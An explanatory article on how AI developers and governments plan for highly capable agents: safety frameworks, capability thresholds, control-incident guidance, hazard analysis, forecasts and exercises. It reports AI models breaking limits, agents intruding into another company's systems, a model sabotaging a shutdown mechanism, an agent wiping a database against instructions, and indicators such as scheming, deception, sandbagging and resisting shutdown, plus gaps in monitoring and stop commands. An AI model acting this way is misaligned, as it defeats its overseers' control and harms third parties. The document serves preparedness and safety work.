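# Preparedness planning for advanced AI: how developers and governments plan for highly capable autonomous systems

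## What preparedness planning is and who does it

Preparedness planning for advanced AI means deciding in advance what an organisation will do if an AI system becomes capable of severe harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. Planners focus on large harms such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that people can no longer control. The companies that build the most capable systems do much of the planning and have published part of it since 2023. Governments also plan, mainly for emergencies too big for one company to handle.

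Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The term does not cover companies that only use those models, such as a bank that runs its help desk on one. Much of the planning now concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. For example, an agent asked to fix a faulty program reads the files, changes the code, runs the tests and keeps trying until they pass.

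A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. The names vary, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* prefers "preparedness framework" on the grounds that "responsible scaling" assumes developers will keep scaling.

Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, described in advance, at which stated safeguards are required. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper quotes a threshold from OpenAI, under which a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a person with only basic training to create a known threat. Safeguards are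 measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with weapons, or protecting its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model and train the refusals away.

Loss of control means that an AI system is operating outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. An example would be a system that breaks out of its developer's network, copies itself to data centres elsewhere and keeps running no matter what the developer does. A control incident can be much smaller. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA), defines it as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach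 its operator's limits. If an attacker plants commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. They also define a near miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. For example, a tester might find an unintended route to the internet in an agent's test environment before the agent has used it.

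The agencies use "super intelligence" for what most people call "artificial intelligence", and the term does not imply intelligence above the human level. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directed federal bodies to use the term in official communications.

### Plans to prevent harm and plans to respond to it

A safety framework is a plan for preventing harm that developers apply when deciding whether to train a model further, use it or release it. An incident plan is for when something has already gone wrong. It specifies who watches for trouble, who may shut the agents down, which records staff must keep and whom they must tell. A company can have a careful framework and still not know how to respond when an agent is found on someone else's server.

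Developers write both kinds of plan for their own systems. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) included a little of the second kind, providing for safety drills and a fast track for emergency decisions. Guidance devoted to control incidents came later, in October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. One is to design security on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Developers who expect this also need a response plan, because some of those exploits will get past preventive measures.

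The agencies also distinguish a control incident from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which companies already know how to handle. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates in the AI system and may cause harm unrelated to hacking. For example, an agent could make unauthorised payments, contact outsiders or move physical machinery. NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guide to account for AI. Participants in the workshop behind that plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

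Governments plan for emergencies that spread beyond one company. In the United States, much of this planning was still unsettled in late 2026. President Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force and given it 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role should be. Its remit reportedly covers how companies report AI incidents and how the government responds (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

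### Two older traditions

Safety frameworks take much of their method from industries in which one accident can kill many people. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation work out how a plant or an aircraft could fail, decide how much risk is tolerable and then show that the design stays below that level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, acknowledges this influence in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* and says where these methods fit AI poorly.

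Nuclear engineers can often quantify a risk because they have records of how often components have failed. AI developers have little history of that kind, so their estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do give often come from consulting experts. A capability threshold therefore usually rests on expert judgement, with no measured failure rate to check it against, even though it may look like an engineering tolerance. A reactor also has one purpose, whereas people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and the biological knowledge that speeds up drug discovery can also help somebody make a weapon. Aviation safety deals chiefly with unintended failures, while AI developers have to plan for people who deliberately misuse a model and look for a way around each safeguard.

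The second tradition, emergency preparedness, comes from fields that have always lacked good base rates. People who plan for pandemics and terrorist attacks do not know when the next one will come or what form it will take, so they build ways to detect many kinds of threat early and rehearse the response. The US government's pandemic preparedness office, for example, is responsible for detecting biological threats, making sure plans exist for particular ones, and keeping the president informed.

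Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to AI in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They describe a plausible emergency in some detail, ask how the government would detect it and what it could do, and note which questions have no answer. In their loss-of-control scenario, a company lets a new model do a large share of its AI research. Tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers and may soon be able to hack its way out of the secure research space. The company continues because it fears that a less careful competitor will get there first. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously.

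Some of the proposals follow from that last detail: a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with developers' employees, and auditors placed inside the companies. Wasil and colleagues also propose written response plans with agreed triggers, and drills to test them. When they wrote, the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risk.

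Their scenario rests on assumptions that researchers dispute, including that AI progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do AI research. They concede that some of the threats become considerably less likely if all the assumptions are false. They claim only that the assumptions are plausible, which is a reasonable standard for emergency planning. A government can sensibly fund a pandemic hotline, for example, without proof that a pandemic will start next year. But plausibility is a weaker basis for expensive measures, and most of the argument about safety frameworks has been over how to justify those.

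### The if-then idea

Planners usually decide in advance which signs of danger will require a response and what that response will be. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. The essay is advocacy by a writer who helped develop the idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it.

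The essay's worked example is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This capability is the tripwire, a danger sign that triggers two conditions. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both conditions are necessary because users can get past a model's refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, and someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals even from a model that resisted every jailbreak. A developer that cannot meet the conditions should not deploy or even store such a model. In practice, that probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the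 tripwire.

People who disagree about when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive can sign the same commitment, which is much of its appeal. Those who expect the capability soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while those who expect it in decades, or never, agree to little more than regular testing. The commitment also helps a company plan. If the company forecasts the capability in two years, it has two years to hire the security staff and harden its systems. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the structure avoids both spending on safeguards too early and applying them too late.

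If-then plans depend on recognising when a model has met the "if" condition. Anthropic's first policy set one threshold at access to a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, and the Federation of American Scientists objected that nobody had defined a substantial increase. Safeguards take money and time, so a developer has an incentive to decide that a vague threshold hasn't been met. Test results are also uncertain, because a model that seems to lack an ability may show it when given different prompts or better tools. The Carnegie Endowment essay therefore suggests starting the response when tests show that a model is close to the threshold.

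*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a hypothetical commitment written in 2020 to pause development if AI ever showed apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that companies should pause now because models have since done that or come close to it. No company made such a commitment in 2020, so none broke one, and something trivial might have triggered such a loose threshold. Still, the example shows how easily people get used to a sign that would once have alarmed them. This is a good reason to write thresholds down early and to watch whether their wording changes as models approach them.

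### From the first policies to the incidents of 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had helped write it and described the general approach in a blog post a few days later. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, which graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower.

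The practice spread through a summit in Seoul, where on 21 May 2024 sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia accepted the voluntary commitments in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. On 7 February 2025, the UK government added four signatories to its record, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) reported that they were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

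According to METR, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by March 2025, and IBM and Samsung had issued similar documents. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed the remaining six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as non-publishers in late 2025. Every signatory had made the promise about the extreme case, but in March 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in only seven of the twelve frameworks. By December it counted eight.

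Legislators began to turn such promises into legal requirements in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and again in September. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), a co-founder of a security company, puts the number of incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October at roughly 30. The figure covers only what developers chose to make public, so it is a poor measure of how often agents breach their limits.

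### The tasks in order

Suppose a developer suspects that its next model will be able to break into well-defended computer networks without help. Its planners first anticipate how that ability could lead to harm, whether through criminals using the model or through the model acting without instructions. They then set a threshold for how capable the model can be before it needs further safeguards, and measure whether the model has reached it. If it has, they protect against the harm, perhaps by restricting access to the model and isolating the systems it runs on, and they have to argue that these safeguards are enough. Someone with the authority to stop the work must decide whether it goes ahead. If the model breaks its limits anyway, staff respond, and the government may have to respond too. Finally, people who did not write the plan check whether the company followed it and whether it worked.

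## Anticipating what could happen: scenarios, hazard analysis, forecasts and exercises

Developers can set thresholds and build safeguards only for harms that somebody has thought of. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) observes that developers mention expert workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. Experts in a workshop are likely to raise the dangers they already work on and may miss one that arises from how two departments work together. Planners can widen the search by writing scenarios, analysing their own organisation for weak points, forecasting when a capability will arrive and rehearsing a crisis.

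### Scenarios and warning signs

A scenario describes a chain of events that could lead to harm. Few published scenarios of loss of control are usable by planners. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They kept a passage only if it described the events in detail or carefully argued how an AI system could cause the outcome, and also fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Of the 40 scenarios that remained, only 12 had outcomes concrete enough for the researchers to estimate their economic cost.

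Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, two in an engineered pandemic and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people. Stix and colleagues wanted to grade them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). They propose three grades:

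- "Deviation" covers minor harm that people can easily contain. One example is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the systems offline.
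- "Strict loss of control" covers permanent harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict. None is a Deviation, the category for losses up to about $1.4 billion. The review adapts that threshold from a US government assessment of national risks. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" should refer only to events above it.

The grading is rougher than it looks. Stix and colleagues used one economic estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph does not distinguish a severe event that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can stop. They also concede that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have helped those four scenarios pass the last filter. They do not estimate how likely any scenario is, so the eight-to-four split shows only which scenarios people have written about in detail.

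The grades are also hard to use in an incident plan because they depend on how an event ends, which staff do not know in the first hour. The wiped database, for example, was a Deviation because the damage stopped there. The US agencies' definition of a control incident is easier to apply during an event because it depends on what the agent did and whether anyone instructed it to.

The review is more useful on prevention. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would allow a system to cause a loss of control, so Stix and colleagues recommend starting with what an operator already decides: the deployment context (what the system is for and where it runs), its affordances (the means it has to affect the world, such as an email account) and its permissions (what it may do with them). For example, an agent that processes a company's invoices has to read the inbox where they arrive and prepare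 the payments. It does not have to send the payments, so the company can withhold that permission and let a clerk approve each batch. The agent probably does not need a web browser either. The company should also ask which other systems would fail if the agent did. Apollo Research advises operators to plan for future systems that could persuade a poorly informed user to grant more access.

People tend to loosen such limits. Once the agent has prepared a thousand payments correctly, employing the clerk will seem like a needless expense. Apollo Research expects such pressures to lead eventually to a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has enough ability and access that a single malfunction could start a disaster. It argues that a loss-of-control threat would then be very hard to avoid forever, because even a system with the right goals can malfunction, and every change to the system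 or its use creates another chance of that happening.

Whether that follows depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 40% over fifty years. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Apollo Research estimates neither the risk nor its trend, so its argument is a good reason to have an emergency plan but gives little idea of how soon anyone will need one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends having such a plan.

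A plan also has to help people recognise that a scenario has begun. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that US analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In their terms an indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

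- scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals of its own while appearing to comply
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system has learned a goal that produced good results in training but does harm in new situations
- drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned after deployment

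The indications are then meant to place the world on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 means a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 means widespread incidents, measurable harm or several indicators in one case. At Level 5, the controls have failed and corrective measures no longer work.

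Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and recent events show how hard it would be to choose one. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they were taking part in a test, which suggests Level 1. But the systems belonged to another company and were in real use, which suggests a higher level. The indications also vary in quality. One is an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Another is the finding that about 12% of AI-generated code has security flaws, which would be a poor warning sign because human programmers write insecure code too.

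The think tank acknowledges that future systems may cause a loss of control in ways nobody foresaw, that a system may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that it may act faster than people can respond. Planners who use the scale should therefore attach actions to its lower levels. For example, a company could tighten an agent's permissions after a single unexplained attempt to get a password.

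### Hazard analysis, step by step

Scenario writers usually start from a disaster, while hazard analysts start from an organisation as it normally runs and look for ways it could become unsafe. Many traditional hazard analysis methods trace an accident back to a broken part. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set those methods aside because people can lose control of an AI agent while every part works as designed. They also decided against assigning a probability to each step towards disaster, because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened.

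They turned instead to methods that examine how people and machines direct one another. The best known is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and car-making. It treats accidents as failures of control, where "control" means any instruction or constraint, from a manager's order to a software setting.

Suppose a developer tests a new agent on programming tasks that run overnight. The test environment is meant to have no internet connection. A duty engineer watches the runs using monitoring software, and the head of testing sets the rules.

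The analysts first list the losses that the company will not accept, which might include damage to somebody else's systems and loss of control over its own. They then list hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One hazard is that the agent acts faster than staff can notice and stop it. The analysts turn this into a requirement that staff be able to notice and stop a dangerous action before it does harm. They also decide what should happen if the company fails to meet the requirement. For example, the agent might be slowed down until staff catch up.

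The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The head of testing directs the engineer, the engineer starts and stops the agent, and the monitoring software sends alerts to the engineer. The analysts also note the assumptions behind each person's or program's actions, because many accidents start from a mistaken assumption. For example, the engineer may believe the environment has no route to the internet because it had none last month.

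In the third step, the analysts check every command in the diagram against the four ways a command can be unsafe in STPA. For the command to stop a run, they might find the following.

| How the command could be unsafe | In the example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The engineer takes a real alert for a known fault in the monitoring software |
| Giving it creates a hazard | The engineer stops the run by wiping the machines, and investigators cannot find out where else the agent went |
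| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The engineer stops the run after the agent has reached an outside system |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The next shift restarts the run before anyone has closed the route to the internet |

Finally, the analysts work out loss scenarios, which explain why each of these might happen. There are several ways the order to stop could come too late, or come in time and have no effect:

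- The engineer sees the alert at once but needs approval from a manager who is asleep. The company could let the engineer stop a run alone.
- The alert waits in a queue behind two hundred others. The company could have the run pause automatically if nobody answers within a few minutes.
- The engineer gives the order, but only a contractor has access to the machines. The company could check at the start of each shift that the engineer's access works.
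- The command ends the agent's session but not the other programs it has started. The company could build a stop command that ends those as well, and test it.

In the first case, the monitoring works and the engineer understands the alert, but the approval rule makes the response too slow. A search for broken parts would probably have missed this problem because no equipment fails.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an imaginary but typical developer whose agent can change the company's own code. They reconstructed its safeguards from documents that real developers have published. One problem they highlight is a stop command that arrives after the agent has produced something harmful. In their reconstruction, a person reviews suspicious activity about 30 minutes after a session ends. If the agent does something dangerous one hour into an eight-hour session, nobody looks at it for another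 seven and a half hours.

They also searched the published frameworks for gaps in authority. They found that a named executive team could approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but found nobody named as responsible for withdrawing that approval. Companies may have assigned that responsibility privately. Using a third method, which looks at how ordinary work weakens safeguards, they warned that a company may upgrade its agent overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of its code first, then check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently.

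Some evidence from outside AI suggests that the effort is worthwhile. Mylius cites a Google pilot study in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, using STPA to analyse a service's reliability. They found defects and concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is Google's own judgement in hindsight, and a service outage is a more familiar problem than an agent that escapes its test environment.

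The results of STPA depend heavily on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They had a language model suggest loss scenarios, which may have skewed what they considered. They also declined to rank their findings, because ranking requires incident, alert and review records that only developers hold. A company using STPA therefore gets a long list of possible failures and still has to decide which to fix first. The analysis can also miss connections that nobody knew to include in the diagram, such as a forgotten route to the internet.

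### Forecasts

Safeguards take time to build, so planners need dates, which a hazard analysis doesn't provide. They can work backwards from a forecast to decide when to start. Suppose a developer needs eighteen months to protect its model weights against a skilled thief, and a forecast gives the dangerous capability a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2031. If the developer will accept a 10% chance of being late, it has to start by the middle of 2027. If it plans around the median, it can wait until the middle of 2030, but it then has an even chance of being late. The early end of a forecast therefore matters more for this purpose than the median, which people usually quote.

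Forecasters disagree widely. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimate that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued for a year, models would manage tasks six to eight times as long. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100.

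These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they predict different things. The AI Futures Project's figure describes a rate of progress on tasks, while the institute's dates are for a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could become dangerously good at breaking into computer networks long before it outperformed nine in ten lawyers and accountants. A developer planning its cyber safeguards therefore needs a forecast for the capability named in its threshold, rather than the 2050 date.

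The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, the forecast was 14% and the score was 33%. The two figures may not refer to the same set of problems, and a miss on one programming benchmark is weak evidence about biology or persuasion. Still, a score more than double its forecast is a reason for planners to start early and allow some margin.

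Some predictions are too vague to check. The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that many industry insiders expect a major AI event within six to twelve months. They may be right, but without a probability or an agreed definition of "major", nobody will be able to score the prediction in October 2027. A planner could make it usable by asking the same people how likely it is that, before then, an AI-assisted attack will interrupt electricity or banking for more than a day.

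### Exercises

Even the right safeguards, ready in time, depend on people to use them under pressure. In a tabletop exercise, officials or staff talk through a simulated crisis while an organiser gives them new information. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held the federal government's first such exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, practising how they would share information and coordinate a response. CISA drew on the exercise for a playbook on such cooperation, which it published in January 2025. The exercise dealt with a conventional cybersecurity incident, so it was of limited help in preparing for an agent that breaks its own operator's limits.

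In "Robot Insurgency", an exercise from the US research organisation RAND, players take the roles of senior US national-security officials who face damaging cyberattacks from an unknown source. Much of the difficulty is finding out who or what is responsible. Officials can threaten a foreign government or negotiate with it, but neither helps if the attacker is an AI system that no government controls.

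Strategy games cover years instead of hours. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held over four years. It describes races that made the simulated world less stable, international agreements that players struggled to maintain, and unexpected crises that changed the course of a game. This evidence comes from the experience of the people who ran the games, and it also reflects the rules, since players will tend to race if the game rewards finishing first. The games can make participants think through unfamiliar choices, but they are weak evidence of what a real government would do.

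The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises showed a real gap in knowledge about the consequences. The institute's working group of AI specialists had already suspected that policymakers knew little about the subject. The organisers were looking for such a gap, and they do not say how they measured it. Still, the finding fits a scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, in which worried employees do not know whom in government to call.

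Exercises are good at exposing practical problems, such as nobody having the right telephone number, two agencies each expecting the other to act, or a decision taking six hours when the scenario allows one. A failure in an exercise is worth taking seriously because a real crisis would usually be harder. Success is much weaker evidence of readiness, because the players knew that a crisis was coming and had cleared their diaries for it, and the organisers chose one they could discuss in an afternoon. A discussion also cannot show whether a safeguard works. The organiser can simply declare that the agents have stopped, but a real stop command might leave some of them running, so engineers have to test it on the actual system. An exercise does not make its scenario any more likely, however vivid the players found it.

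AI companies also rehearse, though the planning Curi describes is largely political. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have privately worked through how the public and politicians might turn against them after a catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It could come from agents that escape an internal test or from a person who misuses a model already on the market. The executives assume that Democrats will be stronger after the midterm elections and will move quickly to shut AI down. They also expect obstacles to a shutdown, because many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download models capable of harm.

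According to Curi, the work consists mainly of educating members of Congress. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to influence the proposals that politicians will consider after an attack. Politicians may well write better laws if they understand the technology before a crisis. But this work only prepares for the debate after an attack, and a bank or water company under attack needs people who have practised stopping the agents and restoring service. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and treat none of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

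## Setting capability thresholds and risk tolerances

Once a developer has decided which harms to plan for, it has to say how capable a model can become before the model needs stronger safeguards. A usable threshold specifies the harm, the people who might cause it, the help the model would give them, and the safeguards required. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model crosses if it can help novices create a known agent, beyond the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then has to tighten security around the model, and add protections against misuse before outsiders can use it.

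Comparing every model with a fixed 2021 baseline lets OpenAI count small gains that add up across models. If it instead compared each new model with the best one already on the market, ten small additions could take a novice all the way to a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023, for its threshold on novel weapons, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI.

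The latest published version of OpenAI's framework, version 2, dates from April 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April 2026 and Anthropic's version 3.4 from July 2026.

### Which risks get a threshold

OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria:

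- Plausible: there is an identifiable route from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it is under way.

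Three "tracked categories" meet OpenAI's criteria for setting thresholds: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI lists five more as "research categories", which it studies without setting a threshold. One is nuclear and radiological weapons, which the company says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting. The other four bear on loss of control and cover a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, perform differently in safety tests than in real use ("sandbagging"), survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown, and undermine safeguards.

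OpenAI says it does not track autonomy and self-copying because nobody has yet worked out in enough detail how they would lead to severe harm. Requiring tracked risks to be measurable is sensible, since a tripwire needs a test, but it also excludes risks that only have poor tests, and poor tests are no evidence that a risk is small. OpenAI partly makes up for this by suggesting a separate report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) if the model reaches High in any category the framework tracks.

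The most disputed omission is persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in its 2023 framework and dropped in 2025. The company says that persuasion does not fit its criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also says it bans using its products for political manipulation and will keep investigating influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi replies that a problem that requires a response from society can also require one from the company. He points to the old Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests.

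OpenAI's argument works reasonably well for ordinary propaganda, whose effects build up slowly and which people could already produce in 2021, but not for a model at the old Critical level, which could persuade a bank's staff to empty its accounts. OpenAI could have kept that extreme case as a research category without tracking everyday influence operations.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Google DeepMind threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because the harm would unfold relatively slowly and society could build defences.

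European rules have since brought persuasion back into OpenAI's risk planning. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has risk tiers for all four in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets such legal requirements. But OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and a model would not cross any of that framework's thresholds by being extremely persuasive.

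### How high to set the bar

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, such as terrorism with known biological or chemical agents, and it needs safeguards before release. A model is Critical if it creates a danger with no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards during development as well.

In biology, a model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended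 critical systems on its own, or can plan and execute a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

When a model reaches High cyber capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards against both malicious users and the model itself before its own staff use the model on a large scale. A model that can break into other companies' networks may also be able to get out of its test environment or disable the software that monitors it, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk.

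OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels of its 2023 framework because they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the full scale still helped people think about how dangerous a model was. Later, in April 2026, Google added lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, in case a model crosses a critical level before the next full assessment.

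Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. The term originally covered both models and safeguards, so an "ASL-3 model" was one that needed ASL-3 protections. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to safeguards and wrote separate capability thresholds. Since February 2026, it has used the levels only for protections it already has in place. For more capable future models, it says what a developer should be able to argue instead of listing required controls, which it found too rigid.

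The current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic elsewhere labels CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The assumed attacker is a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses CB-2 if such a team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred, and take the project from design to release.

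For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. At CB-1 the two sets are similar, and Anthropic expects to meet both. They differ more at CB-2. There, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and policy advice to governments. Its recommendation for the industry is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get around its refusals.

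The Federation of American Scientists' objection to Anthropic's first policy still applies, because there is no agreement on how much help counts as "significantly help". Google's cyber threshold likewise depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving a figure for "severe". Anthropic replies that it can't yet specify which tests will show whether a model has reached a threshold. It stopped fixing its tests in advance in 2024, explaining that preset tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. It acknowledges that developers may therefore have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge.

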